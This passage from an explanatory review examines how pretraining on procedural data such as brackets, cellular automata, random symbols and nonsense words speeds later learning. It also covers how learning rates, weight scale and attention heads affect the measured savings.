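| Mathematics | 1.6 billion tokens | 10.4 million | 86% | 14% |

Jiang and colleagues expected code and mathematics to benefit a lot, because both have strict structure like that of procedural data, but the savings were largest for web text. The web text run was also the shortest, and pretraining generally saves a larger share when there is less data to learn from, so the table doesn't show that procedural data suits language best.

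On web text, each procedural token replaced about 140 ordinary ones, compared with 17.3 in Hu and colleagues' best result. Two million tokens of sorted lists and merged sets can't contain the information in 295 million tokens of web text, so the procedural stage must change how the network learns from the text that follows, for example by giving it operations it would otherwise learn slowly.

The exact figures warrant caution. Jiang and colleagues searched over rules, sequence lengths and training lengths to find procedural data that worked well, which favours procedural data in the comparison. They also did not report a control that used ordinary text for the short first stage. Hu and colleagues had found that such a stage could account for much of the apparent benefit of brackets, and the web text experiment used the same small batches of 32 sequences.

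The effect persisted in larger networks. Models with 1.3 billion weights that first trained on 82 million procedural tokens needed 66% of the web text, or 75% of the code, to reach the same loss as models without procedural data. The gains on later tests were smaller. After a further round of fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, the smaller text model had a perplexity of 32.3 with procedural data and 33.0 without. On ARC-Easy, a set of elementary science questions, accuracy was 38.2% with procedural data and 37.3% without. These later tests compared final scores, so they don't show whether procedural data reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed.

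### A new rule in every sequence

Rule 110 is always the same, so a network can learn it once and store it in its weights. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) generates data in which each sequence follows a different rule. Its automaton is a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A very small neural network determines the next state of each cell from the three-by-three block around it. The weights of this small network define the rule, and they are drawn at random for each sequence and never trained.

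Lee and colleagues turned each two-by-two block of cells into a token and trained language models to predict the grid as it changed over time. They discarded sequences that the compression program gzip could shrink to less than half their size, which removed rules with very simple or repetitive patterns. The model isn't given the rule, so it has to infer it from the earlier grids and then apply it.

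The models, which had 400 million to 3 billion weights, trained on 164 million automaton tokens and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. Even counting the automaton tokens, they were 1.3 to 1.6 times faster to reach the final perplexity of models trained without them, which corresponds to savings of 23% to 38%.

Lee and colleagues made stricter comparisons than Jiang and colleagues did, because they also tried first training stages of the same length that used brackets or ordinary text. The perplexities below are for models with 1.6 billion weights after training on 9 billion tokens of web text.

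| First stage | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 14.66 |
| Web text from another collection | 14.69 |
| Educational web text | 14.66 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 |

Training first on text made no difference, so splitting training into two stages can't explain the result. Yamaguchi and colleagues had found much the same. Both groups used large batches, which supports the suspicion that the strong effect of the text stage in Hu and colleagues' experiments was related to their small batches.

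Lee and colleagues then gave the text stage a large advantage by extending it to 1.6 billion tokens, about ten times the length of the automaton stage, and letting the model keep the token table it had learned. The automaton-trained model still reached 5% lower perplexity, and did so 1.4 times faster. The comparison measures only what a first stage adds to the text that comes later, so it doesn't show that automata teach more about language than text does. A first stage of text mostly repeats what the model is about to learn anyway. Lee and colleagues suggest that models pick up shallow local patterns first when they train on text, but must infer a hidden rule from the start when they train on automata.

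The automaton stage may also help just by providing better starting weights, for reasons unrelated to rules. Stern and colleagues found that the advantage of brackets disappeared when models started from better-chosen random weights. Lee and colleagues tested two substitutes for the automaton stage in a model with 400 million weights. One used a formula that imitates patterns in the attention weights of trained networks, and the other drew random weights that matched simple statistics of the automaton-trained ones. They gave perplexities of 17.81 and 17.77, barely better than the 17.83 of an ordinary start, while the full automaton stage gave 16.32. Simple statistics of the weights therefore do not seem to explain much of the benefit, but these are not the starting weights that Stern and colleagues used, so the disagreement remains.

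The benefit still depended on the later data. The best automata for web text produced the sequences that gzip could compress least, while the best for code were in a middle range, with sequences that gzip reduced to 30–40% of their size. Gzip reduces code to about 32% of its size and web text to 60–70%. So even among data without words, some is closer to the target data than the rest.

Gains on reasoning tests were mostly much smaller than the gains in speed. The tests below use pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the model's k attempts is correct. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems, HumanEval contains short programming tasks, and BigBench-Lite contains varied reasoning questions.

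| Test | Attempts | No first stage | Automata | Brackets | Educational text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| GSM8K | 32 | 36.6% | 37.9% | 37.4% | 35.5% |
| HumanEval | 1 | 6.8% | 7.5% | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| HumanEval | 32 | 13.9% | 13.8% | 14.3% | 12.8% |
| BigBench-Lite | 1 | 15.4% | 15.0% | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| BigBench-Lite | 4 | 25.9% | 36.5% | 22.7% | 33.5% |

On GSM8K, the gain over models without a first stage was statistically significant, but the difference between automata and brackets was not. On HumanEval, the automata brought no significant gain over having no first stage. On BigBench-Lite, the score rose by more than ten points with four attempts but did not rise with one. Educational text produced a similar pattern, with a lower score on one attempt and a higher score on four. A model whose answers vary more can score higher with four attempts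 without being more likely to answer correctly the first time.

A model can train 1.6 times faster but score only slightly higher, because perplexity falls very slowly late in training. A model that is a few percent behind therefore needs many billions of tokens to catch up.

### Photographs

Text, code and mathematics are all sequences of symbols, as procedural data is, so photographs are a harder test. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process the patches as a sequence. They first bypassed the part of the network that reads patches, fed in strings of nested brackets with half of the closing brackets hidden, and trained the network to fill in the missing ones. They then discarded the bracket symbols, reconnected the part that reads patches, and trained the network on photographs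 as usual.

The table shows accuracy at classifying pictures from ImageNet and from the smaller collection CIFAR-100.

| Before training on photographs | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.49% | 68.52% |
| Computer-drawn fractals | 78.06% | 64.61% |
| Attention weights set by a formula | 78.68% | 70.72% |
| Nested brackets | 79.21% | 71.98% |
| Crossing brackets | – | 70.11% |
| Strings followed by a copy | – | 66.44% |
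| Nested brackets in shuffled order | – | 67.22% |

The bracket stage for ImageNet used 3.8 million strings, about 1% of the training budget. With it, the network could match ordinary training while processing about 108 million (28%) fewer images. ImageNet has only about 1.3 million training pictures, so nearly all of the images saved were repeat viewings. The savings are in training time, and do not show that the network could have managed with 28% fewer different photographs.

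Fractals are images, and researchers designed this collection for training vision networks, yet the same number of them helped less than brackets on ImageNet and worsened results on CIFAR-100. Resemblance to the target was evidently not the most important factor. The formula for the attention weights uses no training data, but it achieved more than two thirds of the bracket gain on ImageNet. The same kind of formula barely helped the language models of Lee and colleagues. A good part of the benefit for images may therefore come from a fairly simple change to the starting weights, even if the benefit for text does not.

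### Molecules

In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether procedural data helps because it resembles the target or because it changes the network's inductive bias more generally. They worked with SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. Parentheses mark branches, and pairs of matching digits mark where rings close.

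Three of the five procedural tasks resemble SMILES notation. One uses nested brackets, which are like the parentheses in SMILES, and another uses crossing brackets, which are like the ring digits. In the third, the network is given SMILES strings of random molecule-like graphs and must find the distances between nodes. The other two, reversing a sequence and predicting a cellular automaton, have no obvious connection to molecules. After the procedural stage, each network was trained to fill in hidden parts of the SMILES strings of 250,000 real molecules.

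At the start of this molecular training, the three similar tasks gave the largest advantage. Most of that advantage was gone after several passes through the molecules, and the network trained on the distance task eventually did worse than one with no procedural stage. Friedemann and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, using about 4,000 labelled examples. Reversal now helped most, reducing the error by 4.8%, compared with 3.5% for crossing brackets, 1.7% for the distance task and 1.3% for nested brackets.

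In this experiment, procedural data that resembled molecules gave a head start that soon faded with training on real data, while the best final result came from a task with no particular similarity to molecules. The ranking of the procedural tasks depended on when Friedemann and colleagues measured it and whether they used the molecular training or the final task. An evaluator who recorded only the first few steps of learning would have overrated the data that looked most like molecules.

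The size of the reversal effect is uncertain. The average error fell from 0.408 to 0.389, but repeated fine-tuning runs varied by about 0.012, and each condition had only three runs. On a second dataset with 642 molecules, four of the five procedural tasks raised the average error. A public model trained on about 400 times as many molecules also did worse than the baseline on this dataset, so the dataset may be too small to be informative.

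Friedemann and colleagues got clearer results when they skipped the training on real molecules and fine-tuned directly after the procedural data. In a test on another molecular property, the benefit of training on nested brackets grew steadily as they cut the number of labelled molecules from about 108,000 to 1,000. Hernandez and colleagues found the same pattern for text and code.

They also varied the length of the procedural stage. With 128 types of nested bracket, 6,000 training steps reduced the error on fat solubility by 9.6% compared with random weights. After 24,000 steps, the network could fill in the brackets almost perfectly, but its error on fat solubility was 13.3% higher than with random weights. In four of the five tasks, the benefit rose and then fell as the procedural stage got longer. Shinnick and colleagues saw the same pattern with photographs, as Hu and colleagues had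 with text. If bracket matching were the skill needed for the molecular tasks, the network that had mastered it should have done best. It seems more likely that networks first learn something broadly useful and later adapt their weights too closely to brackets.

Shuffling the sequences removed the benefit for all five tasks, just as it had for recall and for photographs.

### Summaries learned from nonsense

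Some older experiments instead used artificial data to test whether the content of real text was the reason that pretraining on it helped with a task.

Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, invented 5,000 three-letter words, such as "aab", and strung them together at random into documents. They pretrained a small version of the language model T5 on simple exercises with these documents, such as copying out every sentence that contained a certain keyword. They then fine-tuned it to summarise real texts and scored the summaries by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

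On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a network that started from random weights scored 9.9 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, and the standard T5 model, pretrained on real text, scored 39.4. The network pretrained on nonsense scored 35.2, so 86% of T5's gain over random weights could be had without learning from real text what matters in an article. On reports of basketball games, the network pretrained on nonsense slightly outscored the standard model. Averaged over the two benchmarks, pretraining on nonsense gave 95% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining.

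On two other benchmarks, with much shorter summaries, the nonsense provided only 37% of the benefit. Krishna and colleagues' results show that comparing T5 with a network trained from scratch can greatly exaggerate what T5 knew about summarising, and that the exaggeration differs between tasks that look alike. They do not show that real text is useless for summarisation.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit comes from better starting weights for optimisation. For news, their controls suggest a more specific benefit: the nonsense pretraining taught T5 to copy, which helps because many news summaries reuse the article's own words. After an exercise in which T5 put shuffled sentences back in order by writing them out, it scored 28.6 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. It scored only 7.2 when the exercise instead required the correct order as a list of numbers, which involved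 no copying of sentences. An older kind of network with a built-in mechanism for copying words from its input scored 29.7 from random weights, and nonsense pretraining raised this only to 29.8.

Copying can't explain the basketball results. In one exercise, the network had to continue a nonsense document. Every word was random, so the input gave no information about the correct output and the task was impossible to do well. This exercise didn't help with news, but it raised the score on basketball reports from 4.0 to 33.7.

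### Robot control after Wikipedia and random numbers

Something similar happened in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from recordings of earlier attempts, without trying anything itself. One method, the Decision Transformer, treats a recording as a sequence of situations, actions and rewards, and learns to predict the next action much as a language model predicts the next word. In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) found that pretraining on language consistently improved this method on simulated robots and Atari games, while pretraining on sequences of pixels made it worse. This suggested that there was something special about language.

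In *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced Wikipedia as the pre-training data with sequences from a random Markov chain. Each symbol depends only on the one before it, according to probabilities drawn at random, so the sequences have no grammar or meaning. The scores below are averages over 12 datasets recorded from simulated robots, with 20 runs on each.

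| Pretraining data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Random Markov chain | 73.6 |
| Independent random symbols | 71.3 |

Training on data from the Markov chain worked better than training on Wikipedia with a quarter as many updates, and 1,000 updates were enough to match Wikipedia. Knowledge of language was therefore not needed to explain the original gain.

The last row is even more surprising, because independent random symbols contain no pattern that could help a network predict the next one, yet pretraining on them also worked better than pretraining on Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues found the same with a different learning method and a simpler type of network, whose average score rose from 78.0 to 83.7 after pretraining on patternless data and to 84.9 after pretraining on data with a pattern. In the later experiments on recall, photographs and molecules,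 shuffled data brought no such benefit. The gains in robot control must therefore have a different source from most of the gains in those experiments, and it can't be a skill learned from the data. Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining made the later optimisation smoother, but they left the explanation to future work.

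## How learning rates and weight scale change measured savings

Pretraining on patternless symbols improved robot control, which suggests that pretraining can help just by making a network easier to train. How easily a network trains depends on its starting weights and on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Evaluators choose the learning rate, and a poor choice can create savings or hide them.

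### One learning rate, two starting points

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss at that point. In the simplest case, a network has one weight at a distance e from its best value, and its loss is ½he². The number h is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of the minimum. With a learning rate of η, each training step changes the distance like this:

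new e = (1 − ηh) × e

Suppose network A starts at h = 10 and network B starts at h = 1. The threshold is a tenth of the starting distance.

| Learning rate | Steps for A | Steps for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for both | 4 | 45 |
| 0.5 for both | never | 4 |
| 0.1 for A, 1 for B | 1 | 1 |

The three rows use the same two networks and differ only in their learning rates. If A is the pretrained network, savings are 91% at the first learning rate. At the second, A overshoots the minimum, and its distance from it quadruples with each step. When each network has its own best rate, savings are zero.

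Real networks have millions of weights, and the curvature differs between weights and changes during training. Popular optimisers such as Adam adjust the step separately for each weight, which reduces the problem but does not remove it, as a dispute from 2021 shows.

### A frozen language model on images and arithmetic

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, tested the language model GPT-2 on tasks unrelated to language. They froze its attention and feedforward layers, which hold nearly all of the weights. They trained only the input and output layers, the weights that encode position, and the layer norm parameters, which rescale the signals between layers. For one of the image tasks, these made up 0.086% of the network.

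The tasks included classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), predicting how proteins fold, and working out nested operations on digits, such as max(4, 3, min(2, 3)) (ListOps). In a harder version of the photograph task, CIFAR10-LRA, the network receives a greyscale photograph as a sequence of 1,024 pixels.

The frozen language model did about as well as transformers whose weights were all trained from scratch. It scored 38.4% against 38% on ListOps, 72.1% against 70.3% on CIFAR-10 and 12.7% against 9% on proteins, but did worse on MNIST and CIFAR10-LRA. On most tasks it also learned faster than a frozen network with random weights, 3 times as fast on ListOps and 40 times as fast on a bit-string task. Lu and colleagues suggested that attention layers trained on language may be suited to "efficient universal computation".

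The paper itself contained signs of a problem. The 72.1% came from a frozen model with 36 layers, while the network trained from scratch had 3, because larger ones were unstable. When Lu and colleagues let all the weights of the 12-layer GPT-2 change, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.2% to 32.9%. Letting more weights change should not halve a network's accuracy, so the training had probably gone wrong. They had kept the learning rate they used for almost everything, 0.001, and acknowledged that this was not ideal.

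In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They ran each setting three times and chose the best rate on separate validation data. They also repaired the ListOps data, which had lost its closing brackets and everything after the first 512 tokens, making many of the problems unsolvable. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

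| Network | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR10 | CIFAR10-LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, pretrained | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Fully trained, random weights | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Fully trained, pretrained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Tuning the learning rate reversed the ordering, so the fully trained networks beat the frozen ones on every task. A rate of 0.001 is just below the point where the fully trained networks collapse, while the frozen ones still train well there. On ListOps, the four networks ranked differently at every rate that Rothermel and colleagues tried between 0.00001 and 0.001.

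For fully trained networks, language pretraining added 5.8 points on CIFAR10-LRA and a little on MNIST. It made no difference on CIFAR10, and on ListOps the pretrained network scored 1.3 points lower, about the size of the uncertainty.

Better tuning can shrink or enlarge the apparent benefit of pretraining. Among the frozen networks, the benefit on MNIST was 6.3 points in Lu and colleagues' experiments but only 0.5 in the repeat, because the network with random weights had improved from 91.7% to 98.0%. On CIFAR10-LRA, the benefit grew from 2.5 points to 10.5. An untuned learning rate therefore makes the measured savings unreliable, but an evaluator can't tell from that alone whether they are too high or too low.

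Rothermel and colleagues also counted the training steps each fully trained network needed to match the best accuracy of the frozen pretrained one, and savings can be calculated directly from these counts.

| Task | Steps from scratch | Steps after pretraining | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 100,000 | 190,000 | −90% |
| MNIST | 110,000 | 46,000 | 58% |
| CIFAR10 | 70,000 | 43,000 | 39% |
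| CIFAR10-LRA | 180,000 | 53,000 | 71% |

GPT-2 learned from text, so it cannot have had a latent ability to classify photographs from sequences of grey pixels. The savings on the three image tasks must therefore come from general learning speed. On ListOps, the only one of the four tasks that resembles text, pretraining nearly doubled the number of steps needed to reach the threshold. These figures depend on a fairly low threshold for three of the tasks, and on learning rates that Rothermel and colleagues chose for final accuracy rather than speed. Even so, the savings were 71% on a task far outside the pretraining data, in a study with careful tuning.

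The cause may be that pretraining helped the network fit its training images more than it helped it classify new ones. By the end of training on CIFAR10-LRA, the pretrained network classified 91.0% of its training images correctly, against 74.1% for the network trained from scratch. On new images the difference was much smaller, 67.0% against 61.7%.

Both papers are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. Later work, such as experiments that trained models on brackets before photographs, supports the more modest claim that pretraining on one kind of data can help with another. But pretraining on patternless symbols helped with robot control more than text did, which counts against the idea that language pretraining builds special machinery for universal computation.

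### How much of the benefit comes from weight scale

Pretraining changes the typical size of a network's weights as well as their arrangement. If the default starting weights are too large or too small for a task, any pretraining that corrects their scale will speed up learning, whatever else it teaches.

Lu and colleagues tested this by giving a frozen network random weights with the same mean and spread in each layer as GPT-2's weights. This scaling raised accuracy on MNIST from 91.7% to 97.2%, most of the way to the 98.0% reached with the real GPT-2 weights, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.7% to 56.5%. All of these results used the untuned learning rate.

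Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, studied the question in more detail with a small version of T5 with 60 million weights. They fine-tuned it on six tasks: summarising news, answering questions about a passage, translating Java code into C#, predicting which chemicals react to form a given product, and two tasks that turn questions or requests into formal queries. They scored performance on a scale where random starting weights are 0% and the standard T5, pretrained on web text, is 100%. The table shows averages over the six tasks.

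| Starting weights | Share of T5's benefit |
|---|---|
| After 10,000 steps on Wikipedia | 77% |
| After LIME, a set of symbol-substitution exercises | 67% |
| After removing repeats from random sequences | 65% |
| After copying random sequences | 46% |
| Random, with the statistics of the repeat-removal weights | 39% |
| Random, with one kind of layer norm value lowered | 21% |

Each LIME exercise has a rule such as A + B = C, a list of substitutions for its letters, and the result of applying them. The network is given two of these and must produce the third. A much simpler task, removing repeats, gave almost the same benefit.

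For the 39% result, Wu and colleagues replaced each block of weights in the network trained to remove repeats with random numbers that had the same mean and standard deviation as the original block. This destroys any procedure for removing repeats. On average, well over half of the 65% benefit remained, but the amount varied by task, and none remained on chemical reactions.

Before each attention layer, T5 multiplies its signals by layer norm values that start at 1. After artificial pretraining, their averages were below 0.4 in most layers. For the last row of the table, Wu and colleagues set all of these values to 0.2 and left everything else at its default. The score for news summaries rose from 18.9 to 28.2, and accuracy on one of the query tasks rose from 38.6% to 56.4%. Within a sequence, attention scores come from multiplying pairs of these scaled signals, so lowering the value from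 1 to 0.2 makes the initial scores 25 times smaller, and the network starts out spreading its attention more evenly.

Rescaling the whole network worked much less well, so the scale has to be right in particular places. When Wu and colleagues used one common spread for all the ordinary weights and one common layer norm value, performance clearly improved in only two of the six combinations they tried.

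An evaluator who trained T5 from its default random weights would have credited pretraining with gains that changing one setting could also produce. Tuning the learning rate would not have revealed this error. Wu and colleagues had already tried three learning rates on the randomly initialised network and used the best one for every starting point.

The optimiser also affects the measured benefit of pretraining. On news summaries, Krishna and colleagues' small T5 scored 9.9 from random weights, while Wu and colleagues got 18.9 with the same number of articles. Wu and colleagues attribute their different results on this benchmark to using Adafactor instead of Adam. Adafactor also needed only about a third as many steps. Based on the scores in the two papers, pretraining on nonsense provides 86% of the benefit of T5's usual pretraining with Adam, but about 78% with Adafactor.

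### Shuffled weights and sharpened attention

Jiang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about weight scale. For each of their small algorithmic tasks, they took the weights learned from the most helpful procedural data and shuffled them within each layer. Shuffling keeps the same numbers in each layer, so the scale is unchanged, but it removes anything that depends on their arrangement. The table shows average accuracy in percent over ten runs, and the last column shows the share of the gain over random weights that remained after shuffling.

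| Task | Random weights | Pretrained | Shuffled | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 11.3 | 98.9 | 17.2 | 7% |
| Addition | 59.1 | 87.8 | 61.0 | 7% |
| Reversed addition | 76.4 | 90.1 | 82.9 | 47% |
| Sorting | 82.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 72% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that simply rescaling the weights cannot explain the benefits. This is convincing for recall and addition, but less so for sorting, where most of the gain survived, and for reversed addition, where results varied so much between runs that the 47% means little.

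They also added random noise to the pretrained weights. A small amount left recall almost intact, at 98.6%, but five times as much cut it to 50.8%. Addition followed the same pattern, but reversed addition did not. At the higher noise level, it scored 91.0%, slightly higher than without noise.

A further test concerned how narrowly networks focus their attention. Each attention head, one of several parallel units in an attention layer, divides its attention among the tokens in the sequence. Jiang and colleagues measured the spread by entropy:

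H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of attention each token receives. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to attention spread evenly over about 2 tokens, and an entropy of 3 to attention spread over about 20. After pretraining on stacks and fine-tuning on recall, five of the network's eight heads had an entropy near 0.8 and the other three were near 3. Transferring only the three lowest-entropy heads from the pretrained network kept all the benefit, while transferring only the three highest-entropy heads kept almost none.

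To test whether narrow attention was the whole explanation, Jiang and colleagues trained networks from scratch on recall with a penalty that pushed three heads towards an entropy of 0.8. These networks did much worse than those with the pretrained heads, which suggests that a head has to focus on the right tokens as well as on only a couple of them.

The results of Wu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues can both be right, because how much a better scale helps depends on how bad the default was and what the task requires. T5's default layer norm value was evidently a poor choice for several of Wu and colleagues' tasks, so correcting the scale brought large gains. For recall, the arrangement of the weights matters much more, because random weights of any size will rarely retrieve the right marker. Even in Wu and colleagues' experiments, 26 of the 65 percentage points disappeared when only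 the statistics remained.

### A baseline with badly scaled embeddings

The scale of the starting weights can also determine whether a benefit appears at all. Stern and colleagues reproduced one of the cellular automaton experiments of Lee and colleagues, using a model with 400 million weights and about 9 billion tokens of web text. The token embeddings started with a standard deviation of 1 and all the other weights with 0.02, and the automaton stage improved perplexity by 5.4%. When Stern and colleagues lowered the embeddings' standard deviation to 0.02 as well, the model without an automaton stage improved by 9.0%, more than the gain from the automaton stage, and the two models became indistinguishable.

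Lee and colleagues' own test may have missed this. They found that copying weight statistics barely helped, but the token embeddings are reinitialized when the model switches to text, so copying statistics from the trained layers would probably have left the oversized embeddings in place. Training on automata may have helped because the other layers had already adapted to embeddings of that size before training on text began, though Stern and colleagues did not test this.

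They also did not retune the length of the automaton stage after changing the embeddings, and a better-tuned stage might still have helped. An embedding standard deviation of 0.02 is not always best, either. In their later experiments with a billion tokens of text, the best starting weights used a standard deviation of 1 for the embeddings and different scales for the other layers. Weight scale explains the whole effect in this one experiment, but it does not explain the gains from brackets and automata that remained with better starting weights when text was scarce.

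### Fair tuning

According to Stern and colleagues, earlier studies of artificial data, including those of Hu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, largely kept the training recipe fixed while varying the amount of artificial data to find what worked best. Jiang and colleagues did much the same, taking most of their learning rates for text and code from published recipes.

With a fixed recipe, any difference between two models must come from the data, but the same settings can suit one starting point and not another, as with networks A and B. A good recipe designed for training from scratch tends to keep the baseline from looking worse than it should, while trying many versions of the artificial data tends to put the baseline at a disadvantage. If ten versions are all just as useful as the baseline and scores differ only by chance, the best of the ten will still be about 1.5 standard deviations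 better, on average, than a single run of the baseline.

Controls need tuning as well. Stern and colleagues included a control model trained first on ordinary web text. It performed worse when they reset the optimiser between the two stages, which discards the optimiser's running record of recent changes. Earlier studies had reset it, but Stern and colleagues trained their control in one continuous run and recommend that others do the same. To give the artificial data a better chance too, they tried a second optimiser for the artificial stage, as two of the researchers behind the automaton experiments had suggested. It often worked better in small models.

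The fairest way to measure savings is to tune the pretrained model and the one trained from scratch separately, with the same number of trials, and to choose for each the settings that reach the threshold with the fewest examples. Wu and colleagues tune only on the model trained from scratch, which takes less compute. Their method is reasonable for someone worried about exaggerating savings, but it can understate them because the pretrained model may need a different learning rate.

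### When long pretraining makes a model fragile

Tuning can also lead an evaluator to miss a capability. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the language model OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining* and trace it to a growing sensitivity of the weights, so that any change to them, including fine-tuning, does more damage.

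Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, link this sensitivity to curvature. In the example of networks A and B, training is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/h. In a large network, h is the largest curvature in any direction, which researchers call *sharpness*. During training at a constant learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which raises 2/η and allows sharpness to increase further. A fine-tuning rate that was stable for an earlier version of the model may then be too high.

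Calculating sharpness directly takes too much computation for large models, so Rofin and colleagues estimated it by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In two models whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining, the estimate stayed flat until the rate fell, then rose sharply. In one of them, SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning increased at the same point. The timing suggests that the falling learning rate is the cause, though Rofin and colleagues note that they have not proved it.

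They also fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights at different learning rates. At equal loss on the fine-tuning data, those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. This may be because larger steps move a model further from its pretrained state to reach the same loss. In one of the models, doubling the step size roughly doubled how far the internal representations moved but less than doubled the reduction in loss.

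Neither paper shows that heavily pretrained models learn new tasks more slowly. Rofin and colleagues measured the loss of old abilities, and they describe sharper models as more prone both to learn new features and to forget old ones. An evaluator who fine-tunes at a high learning rate could therefore damage a latent capability before detecting it. The model would then have to relearn what it had lost, and savings would look small.

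Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate for fine-tuning that does not hurt performance on the new task. A low rate usually takes more training steps, so evaluators who count steps will tend to choose a higher rate, which is more likely to damage the model. Counting distinct examples avoids this problem, because the model can train on the same small set several times at a low rate without raising the count.

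## Reusable computations left in the network's layers

Poor tuning and badly scaled weights explain only some of the savings. Jiang and colleagues showed with a shuffling test that most of the benefit for recall and addition depended on how the weights were arranged. An arrangement of weights can carry out a computation that a later task may also need.

### What attention and MLP layers do

A transformer stores a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention head computes a *query* and a *key* for every token, and the better the current token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more information the head brings over from that token. Feed-forward (MLP) layers then process each token's numbers separately.

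A reusable computation is a procedure that works the same way whatever the symbols mean. One well-studied example is the *induction head*. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes it as a simple algorithm that predicts B after the sequence A, B, ..., A. Suppose a story mentions "Captain Orlova" and later reaches the word "Captain" again. A head in an early layer has already recorded, at the position of "Orlova", that the previous word was "Captain". At the second "Captain", a head in a later layer uses that record to locate "Orlova" and predict it. The same procedure works for musical notes or invented symbols, and it solves the recall task, where A is a marker and B is its value.

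Another example is tracking which brackets are still open. With one type of bracket, a network can subtract the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones, so `(()(` leaves two open. Hu and colleagues show that for k-Shuffle Dyck, where different types of bracket may cross, a separate count for each type is enough. If the brackets must nest, the network also has to track the type of the most recent unclosed bracket.

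### Removing the heads that do not help with brackets

Hu and colleagues suspected that training on brackets builds a small working part inside the model, and that the model later uses this part for the structure of sentences. They tested this in four steps:

1. They trained a model with 160 million weights on k-Shuffle Dyck.
2. A pruning algorithm gradually removed half of the attention heads, choosing those whose loss did the least damage to predictions on brackets.
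3. They trained the complete model, with all its heads, on web text.
4. They removed the same half of the heads and measured how well the remaining half predicted web text and judged grammar on BLiMP.

"Removing" a head here means replacing its output with its average output, so that the other layers still receive a signal of roughly the usual size.

For comparison, they also tested the model with random halves of the heads and with the half that the pruning algorithm had discarded. The heads selected on brackets did better than both alternatives on both tests, and their advantage over random halves was statistically significant (p well below 0.001). The selected heads did not match the complete model, so processing text also involves heads that are not needed for brackets.

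The two halves seem to support somewhat different abilities. With only the bracket heads left, accuracy fell more on the 27% of BLiMP that tests word forms than on the rest, which tests syntax and meaning. Yet training on brackets had also improved accuracy on irregular word forms, which was 92.1% in the complete models with the bracket stage and 87.9% in those without it. Accuracy was slightly lower with the bracket stage, at 68.9% against 70.5%, on sentences where a word such as "who" stands far from the verb it belongs to, even though these look more like a bracket problem. The bracket stage therefore also had indirect effects on parts of the model that do not handle brackets.

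The experiment shows that heads important for brackets are still important after training on text. It does not show that they still perform the same computation, since every weight could change during that training. It also lacks a control model that never trained on brackets. Heads that are good at matching distant tokens might be important for text in any model, so the overlap could appear even if the bracket training contributed nothing. Finally, removing heads at the end of training shows what the finished model relies on, but savings measure how much faster it learned. To find out which part of a network speeds up learning, researchers have to change the weights before the learning starts.

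### Moving one kind of layer at a time

Jiang and colleagues trained tiny two-layer networks on procedural data. They then copied only a network's attention layers, or only its MLP layers, into a new network, gave the remaining weights random starting values, and trained all the weights on the new task. The table shows average accuracy on recall, in percent, over ten runs. Networks that started entirely from random weights reached 11.3%.

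| First training data | Whole network moved | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
| Reversing a sequence | 33.3 | 98.6 | 7.3 |
| Stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
| Deleting one symbol | 52.6 | 91.8 | 8.4 |
| Set (removing repeats) | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Rule 110 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 8.7 |

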